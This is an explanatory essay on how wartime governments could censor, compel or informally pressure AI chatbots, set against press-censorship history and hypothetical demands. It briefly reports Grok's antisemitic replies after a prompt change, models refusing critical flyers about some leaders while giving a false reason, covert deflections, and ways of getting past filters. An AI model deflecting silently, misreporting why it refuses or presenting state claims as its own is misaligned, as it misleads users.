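# Wartime emergency powers and state control over what AI models say

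## Emergency powers and how a chatbot produces an answer

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use only in war or another emergency that the law defines or the government declares. They let the executive act faster than ordinary lawmaking allows, and in many countries they extend to the press. Governments at war have also shaped what people read and hear in other ways, such as requiring broadcasters to carry official statements and making private requests to editors. AI chatbots, programs that answer questions in ordinary language, are a new channel for a wartime government to control.

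About nine in ten countries have emergency provisions in their constitutions, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024). These provisions specify who may declare an emergency, on what grounds, who must approve it and which powers follow. Most let the executive censor the press and suspend basic rights such as free movement and assembly. In 2017, just under half of the constitutions with emergency provisions named war or aggression as a ground, and more than a third named a national disaster. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014.

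Ordinary statutes also grant emergency powers. In the United States, some are always available to the president, while others require a formal declaration of national emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*. *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018), from the Brennan Center, a New York policy institute, lists more than 130 statutory powers that a declaration may make available. The Brennan Center warns that one of them is a power to take over domestic communications.

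A government may not need emergency powers to control chatbots. *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026) reports on a study of 12 countries and regions whose governments often rely on existing national security or anti-state propaganda laws.

### Four instruments

Censorship is a state restriction on what people may say or publish, whether it applies before or after publication. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, applies it to any suppression of content deemed objectionable, harmful or politically sensitive, including under a company's own safety rules. Under the narrower definition, a company carries out censorship when it withholds casualty reports on a ministry's order, but not when it decides for itself to withhold bomb-making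 instructions. The engineering may be identical in both cases, a point Ball and Hackemann (2026) stress to their fellow AI researchers in *Position*.

A compelled message is a statement that the state requires a private party to make or carry. It differs from censorship, which removes statements, though one order can do both.

Commandeering means that the state takes control of a private company's property, network or production, or orders what the company must supply. Its purpose need not concern speech. A government might seize a telephone network to move troops and also gain control over who can call whom.

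Informal pressure, also called jawboning, is when officials use requests or threats, but no binding order, to try to change what a company publishes. FIRE, an American free-speech group, counts it as a form of government censorship. Distinguishing jawboning from a censorship order is useful in practice because a lawyer can challenge the text of an order, while a phone call may leave no record.

These four terms sort state action by what it does to a company or its speech. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, which that alliance of technology companies, investors, academics and civil-society groups launched in October 2025, sorts it by legal form, into five types:

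- "Hard" governance: binding laws, regulations and court rulings, whether written for AI or general.
- "Soft" governance: non-binding standards, guidelines and principles.
- Investment: public money, or private money that the state steers, for research, computing capacity or favoured firms.
- Procurement and usage: the state's buying power, and the conditions it sets on its own use of AI.
- Diffuse and informal interventions: policies that affect AI indirectly, such as energy policy, together with less transparent dealings such as jawboning.

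States normally impose censorship, compelled messages and commandeering through hard governance. Informal pressure belongs to the last type, and the brief gives American examples: a Missouri attorney general threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias, and members of Congress wrote to xAI about antisemitic posts by its chatbot Grok. Procurement is harder to classify, because a state can influence a model by choosing what to buy. A US executive order of July 2025 limits federal contracts to AI systems free of "top-down ideological bias", so only companies that want those contracts have to comply.

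### From question to answer

When someone in a country at war asks a chatbot where last night's missiles landed, a large language model writes the reply. It adds one small piece of text at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of everything that came before.

The model gets this ability in pre-training, when the developer runs it through an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of internal numbers also known as weights, until it predicts that text well. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the company's sources as public internet material, material from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Developers filter the text first. Ball and Hackemann note that if developers remove every account of an event, the model cannot describe it unless a later stage of training or the conversation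 supplies the facts.

The developer then shapes the model's behaviour in post-training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot's model to give answers like those. In another, the developer writes down principles and trains the model to follow them. Most refusals, in which the model declines a request, come from this stage. Deflections, in which it changes the subject without saying so, can also come from this stage.

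Once the chatbot is in service, the company places a system prompt before every conversation. This is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, covering matters such as tone, role and forbidden subjects. Many companies also run filters, which are separate programs that check users' questions or the chatbot's answers and can block either.

A model's training text doesn't include where last night's missiles fell, because the developer gathered it long before. For recent events, many chatbots search the web. The software fetches pages and adds their text to the conversation, and the model composes its answer from them. A military censor who keeps strike locations out of the newspapers therefore also keeps them out of many chatbot answers, without any contact with the AI company.

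Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without its developer. The developer's system prompt and filters stay on the developer's servers, but whatever training has put into the weights goes along with every copy. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models and found that Chinese-developed ones were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. The gap appeared among open-weight models too. Their tests could not show which layer produced it, but a restriction in the weights would operate wherever the model runs. Someone who downloads the model can remove much of what post-training put in by training it further, which users of a hosted chatbot cannot do. A government's order to the developer therefore does not change copies already in circulation.

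### Why a chatbot is harder to watch than a newspaper

A newspaper prints one text for all its readers, and a reader who finds a blank column knows that something is missing. Social media censors remove posts, whose authors will notice when they disappear. A chatbot has no fixed stock of items to remove. Liu and colleagues describe restrictions on chatbots as attaching to requests, so they apply to every new question and wording. They also reach work that no press censor handled, such as translating a foreign report or drafting a leaflet.

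A company can rewrite a system prompt in moments at almost no cost, and the change can reach every conversation at once. Ball and Hackemann describe what appears to be such a case. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from Grok that he disagreed with, and the chatbot's tone soon shifted. Some of the new instructions, including one to be more "politically incorrect", also set off antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler. No state was involved, but the episode suggests how quickly and clumsily a government order could take effect.

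The effect spreads beyond the company's own chatbot, because other firms build products on the same model. The Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions, raised this concern after testing ten commercial models. It reported in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders in countries with permissive speech laws, and 34% for countries with restrictive ones. The Board sent its requests from Australia to models that ran mostly in the United States, so the restrictive laws did not apply. It used a small number of prompts and could not establish the cause, which might be the training text, deliberate limits or both.

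Answers are also private, and they vary. Two people who ask the same question may get different wording, or one may get a reply and the other a refusal, because each piece of text is chosen partly by chance. Answers also vary by language. In tests by Liu and colleagues, questions in Chinese drew more deflections where other languages drew open refusals. An outsider who wants to detect a restriction has to ask the same question many times, in several versions, and compare the answers.

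Only the user who receives a refusal sees it, and the chatbot's explanation is poor evidence of the real reason. The Oversight Board found that models refused to write flyers criticizing Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, citing a general policy against criticism of named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. A user in wartime could not tell from the reply whether a ministry, a company lawyer or an accident of training had caused the refusal.

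Control over a chatbot is still incomplete. Users can rephrase a question or switch to a rival service, and Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to get around.

For now, most people have other sources of news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. The share was 17% in the youngest age group, and only 1% of all respondents called AI their main source of news. Figures for politics depend on the question asked. Calvet-Bademunt cites a survey from before the 2026 US midterm elections in which about one voter in five had asked a chatbot about elections and politics. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* describes a poll in which 9%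 of American voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or decide how to vote.

Whether these users check the original report may matter as much as how many of them there are. Across 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original report. By these self-reported figures, roughly half of chatbot news users do not routinely do so.

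### Four demands on one company

In the following hypothetical case, the government of a state at war makes four demands of a company that runs a widely used chatbot.

| Demand | Instrument | Type in the Global Network Initiative scheme |
|---|---|---|
| A. Refuse questions about where missiles have landed | Censorship | Hard governance |
| B. Give only the official casualty figure | Compelled message, with censorship of other figures | Hard governance |
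| C. Supply the military with a version without usage limits | Commandeering | Hard governance |
| D. "Be careful" about criticism of the war (an unwritten request) | Informal pressure | Diffuse and informal |

Demand A has the clearest military reason, since an enemy can use reports of impacts to correct its aim. But a woman whose parents live near the port also asks about impacts, and so does a historian researching a strike in an earlier war. The company would have to write a rule in advance for all of these people, whereas a newspaper censor rules on one article at a time.

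The difficult word in demand B is "only". A chatbot that gives the ministry's figure and names the ministry as its source is carrying an official message. If it also leaves out a higher count by a foreign news agency, it is hiding that count from users, and those who never open the sources would have no reason to suspect it.

Demand C concerns usage limits, which are the company's rules on what customers may do with its model and the refusals that enforce them. It does not affect what the public reads. If the company had already published the weights, the military could download the model and train many of the refusals away, and the order would matter much less. In a similar real dispute, over how freely the military could use the company's tools, President Trump recently told every federal agency to stop using the technology of Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and Defense Secretary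 Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to an opinion article critical of the US government in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026). Those measures penalised a supplier that would not agree to the government's terms, whereas demand C orders the company to supply.

Demand D rests on no legal power, so the government can make it without declaring an emergency and can deny having made it. The demand also does not define criticism, so the company has to guess whether the term covers a question about the cost of the war or a request for help with a letter to a member of parliament. If the company expects trouble for allowing too much and none for refusing too much, it will probably refuse more than the official who telephoned intended.

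## Censorship of military information

A demand that a chatbot refuse to say where missiles have landed has close precedents in print and broadcasting. During the Second World War, the United States asked its press to withhold such information. Britain still makes these requests, through a committee on which journalists outnumber officials. Israel requires journalists to submit security stories to a military censor before publication. In May 2025, while fighting Pakistan, India ordered a social media platform to block accounts.

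### The US Office of Censorship

The First War Powers Act became law eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It let the president censor mail, cables, radio and other communications between the United States and foreign countries, and anyone who evaded the censors risked ten years in prison. The act did not cover what American newspapers printed at home. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship by executive order on 19 December 1941, according to EBSCO's *U.S. Office of Censorship*. He chose Byron Price, a journalist at the Associated Press, to run it.

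Price's Office could compel censorship of messages crossing the border, but relied on requests within the country. Its examiners opened international letters and read cables, and they could cut passages or stop a message. At its peak the Office had more than 14,000 employees, most of them handling mail. Its Code of Wartime Practices, a pamphlet first issued in January 1942, asked newspapers and radio stations to leave out subjects such as troop, ship and plane movements, fortifications, weather and casualty lists. VCU Libraries' *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* summarises the broadcasters' version of 1942. That version also covered damage from enemy attacks, which is close to demand A, and ruled out telephone calls on air because nobody could vet them.

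Journalists applied the Code themselves. The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) addressed each station manager as a "voluntary censor". Price insisted that no agency could give newspapers orders. "All we can do is request," he said in a wartime news report reproduced in *America at war! (1941–)*, and he worried that people with private reasons for killing a story would use the Code as an excuse. If an editor ignored the Code, the Office could only recommend that the Justice Department investigate a possible breach of the Espionage Act, as Columbia Journalism Review explains. Otherwise Price relied on shame and persuasion.

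The best-known breach came on 7 June 1942, when the Chicago Tribune reported that the US Navy had known in advance about Japan's plan to attack Midway. A careful reader could work out that the Americans were reading Japanese naval codes. The paper's managing editor pointed out in his defence that the Code restricted reports about American ships but did not mention enemy ships in enemy waters. The government took the case to a grand jury, which declined to indict anyone after the Navy refused to hand over secret evidence. Japan seems not to have noticed the story.

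The same list also restricted much harmless material. According to PBS's *Reporting America at War*, sports reporters could not mention the weather, and stations cut back on lost-dog notices and song dedications in case spies had hidden messages in them. Editors could not tell a coded dedication from a real one, so all of them became suspect.

Price ended press censorship in August 1945, as soon as Japan surrendered. President Truman signed the order abolishing the Office in September, and it closed in November. Price advised him to rely on voluntary cooperation again in any future war, and to let only people who disliked censorship run it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Price reluctantly agreed to return to the job if war broke out with the Soviet Union, according to Phi Delta Theta's *Byron Price*.

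### British defence notices

The Defence and Security Media Advisory (DSMA) Committee runs Britain's system, which journalists still call D-notices. A senior Ministry of Defence official chairs the committee, and its media members outnumber the officials by about four to one. Under the rules in the committee's *How the system works*, officials cannot issue a notice without the media members' consent. The committee's *Standing notices* sets out the five standing notices, which cover military operations, weapons, the methods of special forces and intelligence agencies, sensitive sites, and the personal details of people in sensitive posts.

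In a particular emergency, the secretary of the DSMA Committee, a retired brigadier, can also email a confidential letter to all editors. The committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2024) confirm that one went out in October 2023 about movements of British forces in the Middle East. Sykes (2025), writing for the campaigning outlet The Canary, quotes from the letter, which concerned press reports that special forces had deployed there.

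An editor who receives a notice has no legal duty to act on it. A journalist with a sensitive story can ask the secretary for advice. The secretary consults the department concerned, checks whether the facts are already widely public, and suggests a way to avoid damage, such as blurring a face or dropping a name. The editor then decides what to publish. According to the DSMA Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions*, embarrassment to the government is not a valid ground for advice. The committee can try to persuade editors but cannot penalize them. Its secretary, Geoffrey Dodds, told Computer Weekly that no journalist would speak to him if he had any power to impose sanctions.

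The committee says that a voluntary system cannot, by definition, be censorship. On a strict definition that is right, and it holds for the American Code too, because both are official requests. They differ from a threatening phone call in that editors helped to write the notices and anyone can read the standing ones. However, the secretary's advice does not protect an editor from the Official Secrets Act, and a department that is worried enough can call the police or ask a court for an injunction. After a leak of the personal details of Afghans who had sought British help, a journalist first took the secretary's advice not to publish. A judge later granted a super-injunction, an order whose existence nobody may report.

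The caseload is small. The secretariat received 52 requests for advice in the six months to April 2026, reports the DSMA Committee (2026). Nineteen came from the media, 17 from officials and 16 from the public, and only three concerned current or recent military operations. Small numbers allow a human being to think about each case, and the results can be quite fine-grained:

- After activists broke into an air base in 2025, a journalist planned an article on weak points in the perimeters of airfields. The imagery was on Google Earth. The editor ran the article but withheld the airfields' names, their locations and the vulnerable sections, according to the DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2025).
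- A defence editor asked about two claims: that American special forces aircraft had landed at RAF Fairford, and that British special forces had helped the United States seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The secretariat had no concern about the first and advised against the second, as the DSMA Committee's *Minutes of a Meeting Held in the Ministry of Defence* (2026) record.
- One government department worried that a documentary on the 2018 Salisbury poisonings would show secret decontamination methods. The footage turned out to have been on the internet for more than eight years, so the notices did not apply.

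The committee itself calls the system imperfect. Some small outlets have never followed it, and foreign websites are outside its influence.

### Israel's military censor

In Israel, journalists must send any security-related article to the censor, a unit of military intelligence, before they publish it. This requirement comes from emergency regulations that Britain issued in 1945, when it ruled Palestine. The Committee to Protect Journalists describes the censor's jurisdiction as broad in *Under the radar, Israel steps up censorship and suppression of independent reporting* (2025).

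Haggai Matar of the Israeli magazine +972 described how Israel's military censorship works in a June 2026 article, which appears in French in the Université populaire de Toulouse's *15 articles par jour*. Editors decide which items to submit. The censor may intervene only when it is nearly certain that publication would do real harm to state security, but its long list of security subjects includes troop positions and the targets of missile strikes. It can also act after publication, and last year it made the newspaper Haaretz take down a column describing where Iranian missiles had hit Tel Aviv. An outlet that disobeys risks fines, suspension, closure or prosecution. Outlets may not tell their audience that the censor has changed a story.

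+972 has collected yearly figures through freedom-of-information requests:

| Year | Items submitted | Banned | Partly redacted | Share banned or redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2023 (yearly average) | just under 12,000 | about 320 | about 2,300 | about 22% |
| 2024 | 20,770 | 1,635 | 6,265 | 38% |
| 2025 | 17,176 | 753 | 4,974 | 33% |

These are counts of interventions, and the censor refuses to break them down by outlet or reason. They therefore don't show how many of the bans protected soldiers and how many protected politicians. Matar reports one case that suggests political protection, in which the chief censor allegedly removed stories about Prime Minister Netanyahu's son buying a home abroad. The stories came out anyway.

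Israel's compulsory censorship also misses some material. In 2023 editors submitted 10,527 items, and the censor found another 3,415 that they should have submitted and 414 that outlets had published against its orders, according to +972 Magazine's *Israeli military censor bans highest number of articles in over a decade*. Israeli journalists often publish abroad what they cannot publish at home. Channel 14, an ultranationalist station, repeatedly aired sensitive battle plans in 2025 without facing a penalty. The Yeshiva World's *CENSOR CLASH* reports that a deputy minister, Almog Cohen, refused the censor's request to delete a post on X about an air force officer, saying the details were already public.

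Israel tightened its rules during the 2026 war with Iran. The censor told the press to get approval for reports on impact sites in Israel, stocks of munitions and interceptors, and weaknesses in defence, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Israel's Censor Unit Revs Up* (2026). In June the military sent out broader instructions, including to the German weekly Die Zeit, according to Gann's *Israels Armee verschickt neue Zensurvorgaben an Journalisten* (2026).

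The censor's work still leaves some visible traces. A CNN anchor in Tel Aviv told viewers that she could see interceptors going up and that the network would not show them. In 2025 the Israeli site Walla reported that Netanyahu's office at military headquarters was unusable and needed renovation, but did not say what had happened to it.

### India's blocking orders of May 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025. On 8 May the platform X announced that the Indian government had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts in India, including those of international news organisations, and that its local staff could face prison if it refused. X said that for most of the accounts the government had not identified which posts broke the law. X blocked the accounts, but only for users in India, and objected that blocking a whole account also censors everything its owner might post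 in future.

India usually issues orders to block accounts under section 69A of its Information Technology Act, an ordinary law that does not require a declared emergency. The government could not review posts in advance or call an editor, so it acted against accounts instead. This was quick but crude, because blocking an account over one false report about an air strike also removed the train times and shelter addresses it had posted.

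### Fitting these systems to a chatbot

Officials designed these systems for the post, newspapers, radio or social media, so how each would work for demand A is a matter of inference.

Israel's design fits chatbots worst. Its censor reviews finished texts before publication, and did so about 47 times a day in 2025. A chatbot writes its replies on demand, within seconds, so an officer could not read each one first. The censor would instead have to review the wording of the chatbot's rules, a list of forbidden topics and places, and a set of test questions that each new version must handle correctly before release. If the censor did not trust the tests, it could forbid the whole category, as the United States did with telephone calls on air, and have the chatbot refuse every question about the war.

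Testing a chatbot gives a censor less assurance than reading an article does. If the censor asks 1,000 questions and gets no forbidden answer, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about three in 1,000 such questions would produce one, because replies vary by chance. Even this holds only if the test questions resemble the ones people really ask, and someone trying to get around the rule will ask different ones.

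Applied to AI models, the American design would have a voluntary domestic part and a compulsory part for communications across the border. Domestically, the government would publish a list of subjects and leave the company to write the rule. This is also the easier course legally, since American courts rarely let the government block publication in advance. An editor who reads such a list literally may publish too much, which was the Tribune's problem, but a cautious company will read it broadly and withhold too much in every conversation. The compulsory part is less obvious and more intrusive. The 1941 Act covered mail, cable, radio "or other means of transmission" across the border, and a new statute in the same words would arguably cover a conversation between a user abroad and a chatbot running on American servers. The state could then read the user's questions as well as restrict the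 answers.

The useful part of Britain's system is that publishers can negotiate what to withhold, as when the airfield article appeared without the details that would have helped an attacker. A chatbot could similarly confirm that missiles had hit the city and name the open shelters, but withhold the streets and coordinates of the strikes for a day or two. But the secretariat handles only about two requests a week, so the company could ask it about types of question, not individual answers. The company may also be based abroad, and the committee says it already has no influence over foreign websites.

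India's method would be the simplest to copy, because a company can make a chatbot skip listed sites in its web searches without changing the model. The chatbot would then lose everything those sites publish, but would still find the same strike location on any site the government had not listed.

### What a strike-location rule would block by mistake

The military purpose of demand A justifies withholding precise and recent locations that are not already public. A rule based on topics will cover far more than that, and also less, as these invented questions suggest:

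| Question | Would the answer help an enemy aim? | Likely result under a topic rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which roads out of the port district are safe? | Slightly | Refused |
| What did the ministry announce about last night's strike? | No | Refused |
| Where did V-2 rockets hit London in 1944? | No | Refused by a crude filter |
| Which schools in the city are closed tomorrow? | Possibly, when combined with other answers | Answered |
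| Where was this photograph of a damaged street taken? | Yes | Answered |

If a government bans AI models from reporting missile strikes, the most serious mistake would be refusing to help a person decide whether to leave. That person needs to know which roads, bridges and hospitals are damaged, which is nearly the same information as where the missiles fell. An exemption for safety advice would help, but someone has to write it before the first raid, and an enemy can disguise a question as a request for safety advice.

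British notices do not cover information that is already widely available. A similar exemption would let a chatbot repeat a ministry statement or a major newspaper's report, but demand A would then forbid little, because a chatbot that searches the web mostly finds published material. Without the exemption, the chatbot would refuse to tell users what they could read on the ministry's own site.

One good argument for restricting a chatbot more than a newspaper is that it can combine scattered facts. The British secretary dealt with a case in which personnel at sensitive bases had uploaded their running routes to the fitness app Strava, and a journalist had worked out what the routes revealed. Each run was public and of little use on its own, but together they could help an adversary identify and blackmail the runners. The secretary advised against publishing anything that could reveal how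 to get into the sites. A chatbot could combine information about road closures, power cuts and photographs in a similar way for anyone who asked. A rule against working out a new location from such clues would be narrower than demand A and closer to its military purpose.

A time limit would protect most historical questions if the filter could tell an old strike from a new one. But censors sometimes restrict historical records too. Matar reports that since Israel's State Archives began putting its files online in 2016, the military censor has reviewed which ones may appear, and documents that archivists had opened long before have disappeared from public view. In 2025 the censor reviewed 3,422 files and said it had approved the great majority unchanged. A chatbot trained on the online archive, or one that searches it, would have the same gaps even without a censorship rule of its own.

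Even a fairly good filter would make many mistakes, because most people who ask about strikes are not spies. Suppose a chatbot gets 100,000 questions about the war in a day, and 1,000 of them ask for a sensitive location. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly stops 10% of the others would refuse 950 questions correctly and 9,900 by mistake, so about nine in ten refusals would be errors. The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever forbidden questions are rare.

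### What it would miss

The same filter would let 50 sensitive questions through each day, and an enemy may need only one answer. Some would be deliberate attempts to get around it, written in another language or broken into harmless steps. Others would not look like questions about missiles. In the table's photograph example, the user supplies a picture and the chatbot names the street by recognising a shop sign, which a list of forbidden words would not catch.

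Restricted information would also be available outside the company's service. Israeli reporters who cannot publish at home take their stories to foreign outlets, where a foreign chatbot would find them. An enemy intelligence agency can run an open-weight model on its own computers and feed it whatever its agents and the foreign press supply. Demand A would hardly affect that agency, but it would affect the woman with parents near the port the first time she asked.

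## Compulsory government messages

Under demand B, the company must put the ministry's casualty figure in front of its users as well as keep other figures from them. Governments have long placed their own words in private newspapers, cinemas and radio programmes, sometimes by order and more often with the owners' help. The cases differ in how much the audience can tell about the source, and they fall into three grades:

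- A labelled notice is an official text that the publisher presents as official.
- An unlabelled text is one that officials wrote, or briefed someone else to write, and that reaches the audience without any sign of this.
- An adopted account is the state's version of events, which the publisher must present as its own.

The American schemes of the two world wars relied mostly on volunteers, so most of the messages they distributed were not strictly compelled. They are still a good record of how labelled and unlabelled messages work on a large scale.

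### The Committee on Public Information

President Woodrow Wilson created the Committee on Public Information, chaired by George Creel, in April 1917, days after the United States entered the First World War. One of its divisions, the Four Minute Men, sent local volunteers into cinemas to speak for four minutes during the intermission. In its final report, the Committee on Public Information (1920) counted 75,000 speakers, 755,190 speeches and a total audience of 314,454,514.

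Local branches reported about 202 million of the listeners in the last figure, and the Committee estimated the rest. The total would mean nearly three talks for every American, at an official cost of about $100,000.

Before each talk, the cinema showed a standard slide with the speaker's name and a statement that he spoke under the Committee's authority. The speaker wrote the talk himself from a bulletin that listed points to emphasise and lines of argument, and he had to stay within its "policy limits". The audience therefore heard a neighbour make the government's case in his own words.

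The Committee issued about 6,000 press releases in a year and a half and sent a weekly digest of war news to more than 12,000 papers. It estimated that the press used 20,000 columns of its material a week. Editors were free to ignore it. Some papers printed the copy unchanged, and others worked it into their own feature articles, where readers would have struggled to tell the government's sentences from the newspaper's.

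The Committee had more leverage abroad. Film companies needed its approval to get an export licence, and they agreed to fill foreign orders for American films only if the orders included some American propaganda. Cinemas in neutral countries, some of them German-owned, had to take the propaganda to get Charlie Chaplin films. By the Committee's account, nearly all gave in.

### War messages in radio serials

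By the Second World War many Americans distrusted official propaganda, partly because they remembered the Committee's work. According to Gerd Horten's *Uneasy Persuasion*, a history of wartime government radio, the openly official series *This Is War!* ran on all four national networks for thirteen weeks in 1942 and drew about 20 million listeners a programme. An internal survey found that the audience was mainly better-educated, more prosperous city people, who needed the message least. Some listeners wrote in to complain that the series stirred up hatred.

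The Office of War Information, which Roosevelt set up in June 1942, also ran a scheme that reached almost everybody else. People in the radio industry had proposed it, and the Office took it over from an earlier agency. *Informing the Public*, a chapter of an official history of the wartime government, stresses that the industry had to volunteer its services.

Under the Network Allocation Plan, government departments submitted requests, and the Office chose each week's subjects and assigned them to particular programmes. It sent each programme a fact sheet, which the programme's own writers turned into a script. Every commercial network programme carried these messages on a set share of its broadcasts. *Radio In Wartime*, a critical study by the Chicago radio producer Dryer, reports that local stations had a separate plan, with a quota of 15, 20 or 25 messages a day depending on their network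 ties.

Broadcasting's *Radio Does Big Job for Government* (1943), an article by the official who ran the plan, reprints one of the scripts, from a December 1942 campaign to keep civilians off the trains at Christmas. A girl of about ten asks whether Daddy will be wearing his uniform when he comes home, and her mother explains that he can't get a seat. An announcer then asks listeners whether they could have that on their conscience. The printed script does not name the government. The script aired in a daytime serial on two networks in one day, and 64 other programmes covered the same subject within two weeks.

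The Office estimated that the plan could reach more than half the population every day. The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's trade body, reported a running total of 54,560,257,000 "listener impressions" between April 1942 and July 1944 (NAB, 1944). An impression is one message broadcast once to one person, so the total is about 420 for each American, or one every two days.

These numbers come from people who had an interest in reporting large ones, and they measure how many people the messages reached without showing whether people believed them. The director of defence transportation gave radio much of the credit for the Christmas campaign, but other media had carried the same appeal. The glider campaign of July 1942 is better evidence of the messages' effect, because only the plan carried it. The government had found almost no volunteers to train as glider pilots, but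 after two weeks of messages it had 30,000.

Leaving off the label lets a government message reach people who would listen to a serial but switch off a government programme. The objection is that some of these listeners would have discounted the message if they had known who ordered it.

Holding federal licences gave stations another reason to cooperate. Dryer quotes CBS president William Paley warning Congress in 1942 that regulators could shape programmes without a formal rule: "A quiet word to broadcasters could well be enough."

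### British powers to order an announcement

In Britain, section 336 of the *Communications Act 2003* lets any minister require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to direct licensed broadcasters to carry a particular announcement. The direction can specify when they must air it. The minister needs only to consider the requirement appropriate to their role, so the power also applies in peacetime. If the announcement concerns an emergency, broadcasters must make it accessible to people with disabilities.

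The BBC has a similar duty under a separate arrangement. In 1972, a minister told Parliament that any minister could require the BBC to broadcast an announcement (Hansard, Parliament's official record, 1972). The duty still exists and now extends to the BBC's online services.

In both cases the broadcaster may tell the audience that it is acting on a minister's instruction, but it does not have to. Israeli editors have less freedom, since they may not reveal that the censor changed a story.

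British governments have kept announcements separate from news. A 1962 agreement on handling news in a war emergency let the BBC decide whether an item might harm the national interest, though the BBC promised to consult the government closely. According to Hansard (1986), the government said that nobody had ever used the agreement. An announcement under section 336 interrupts the news, but the newsroom can still report that the minister is wrong.

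### Russia's official-sources instruction

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian media regulator, Roskomnadzor, told outlets covering the "special operation" that they were "required to use information received exclusively from official Russian sources", as quoted in Interfax's *Media outlets required to use info from official Russian sources*. Outlets that spread what the regulator called false information risked being blocked and fined up to five million roubles, then about $62,600, according to Amnesty International's *Russian Federation*.

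Roskomnadzor justified the instruction by citing Article 49 of Russia's media law, which requires journalists to check that information is authentic before they publish it (Richter, 2022, *Limiting freedom of the media in times of war*). Two days later the regulator added that "only official Russian information sources have reliable and up-to-date information" (Interfax, 2022). On that reading, journalists could meet the requirement only by relying on official Russian sources, even if they had interviewed witnesses in Kharkiv.

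The instruction restricted outlets' sources but did not dictate their sentences, so an outlet could still write "the ministry says". But an outlet with only one permitted source has no independent account of the fighting, and the government also insisted on its own name for the war. Anything the outlet published about the fighting in its own voice would therefore be the state's account.

Enforcement went further than the wording. Human Rights Watch (2022) reports that, earlier the same day, Roskomnadzor threatened to block Prospekt Mira, a news outlet in the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, unless it deleted news about the shelling of Ukrainian cities. Roskomnadzor made this threat even though the item included video from RIA Novosti, Russia's state news agency, as well as from CNN.

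According to the press-freedom group CPJ, Roskomnadzor later applied the same rule to mobilisation, allowing only information from federal and regional executive bodies. Russia's parliament had passed a law in March 2022 against "fakes" about the armed forces. A state can also get many channels to carry the same account by combining their output, as in Ukraine's joint wartime television broadcast.

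### Demand B in each form

The chatbot versions that follow are hypothetical. Suppose the ministry says that 1,200 soldiers have died, while a foreign news agency has counted 3,100 deaths from graves and obituaries. A user asks how many soldiers the country has lost.

| Grade | Form in a chatbot | What the user would read | What the user could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled notice | A banner above the conversation | "Ministry of Defence: 1,200 killed. Shown by government order." The model's own answer follows. | The source and the order |
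| Unlabelled text | A required source at the top of the search results | "According to the Ministry of Defence, 1,200 soldiers have died," with a link | The source, but not the order |
| Adopted account | An answer in the model's own voice | "About 1,200 soldiers have died in the war." | Neither |

The banner does not make the government's count the only one users see, because the company's software displays it separately and the model can still report the agency's count of 3,100 underneath. To suppress other counts, the government would have to add a censorship order. A user who asked about other counts might then get a refusal right below an official notice, and many people would correctly infer that the government was hiding them.

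A required source is harder to spot. The government could order the company to put the ministry's page first in every web search the chatbot makes about the war. Unlike the radio scripts, the chatbot's answer would name the ministry, but the user still could not see that an order put the page there. The answer might include the higher count in a later sentence, or the model might drop it when the user asks for a short answer.

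A careful user could open the links, notice that the ministry is at the top whatever the question, and try the same question on a foreign service. However, many people who get news from chatbots do not routinely open the links.

A compulsory government message is very hard to detect when the model presents it as its own answer. One line in the system prompt, telling the model to treat the official figure for losses as established, might be enough to produce such an answer. If the user asked where the number came from, the model might name the ministry or just repeat the figure, depending on its other instructions. The figure would also carry over into whatever the user was making, such as a school essay or a chart of monthly losses, where readers could not ask the model about its source.

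In this form, the chatbot works like the Four Minute Men without the slide that said whose authority they spoke under. The Committee needed 75,000 people to put one bulletin into thousands of different wordings, whereas a model routinely rewords a message for each user. Listeners who heard about Christmas trains on one programme after another could guess that somebody had organised it. Two chatbot users who compared answers would find the same number in different wording, as they would if the number were true, so they would have less reason to suspect coordination.

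A company that displays a ministry's banner is passing on the ministry's claim, but if its model has to present the ministry's account as its own, the company is making the claim itself. In compelled-speech cases, American courts have been strictest about orders that require this.

### Air-raid and evacuation alerts

The strongest case for compulsory messages is an air-raid warning or an evacuation order. People have minutes to act, and the government has the radar and controls the roads. A company might delay the warning to check it, or pass on a rumour that sends people the wrong way. Labelling the message as the government's helps, since people obey a warning partly because of who issued it. An alert doesn't need to be unlabelled or presented as the AI model's own account.

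A chatbot would most naturally show a compulsory government message as a banner with the exact official words, the time of issue and an expiry time. The model should not rephrase the message, since even a small change to an instruction such as "leave by the eastern bridge before six" could make it wrong. A banner reaches only people who have the chatbot open, so it would add to sirens and phone alerts without replacing them.

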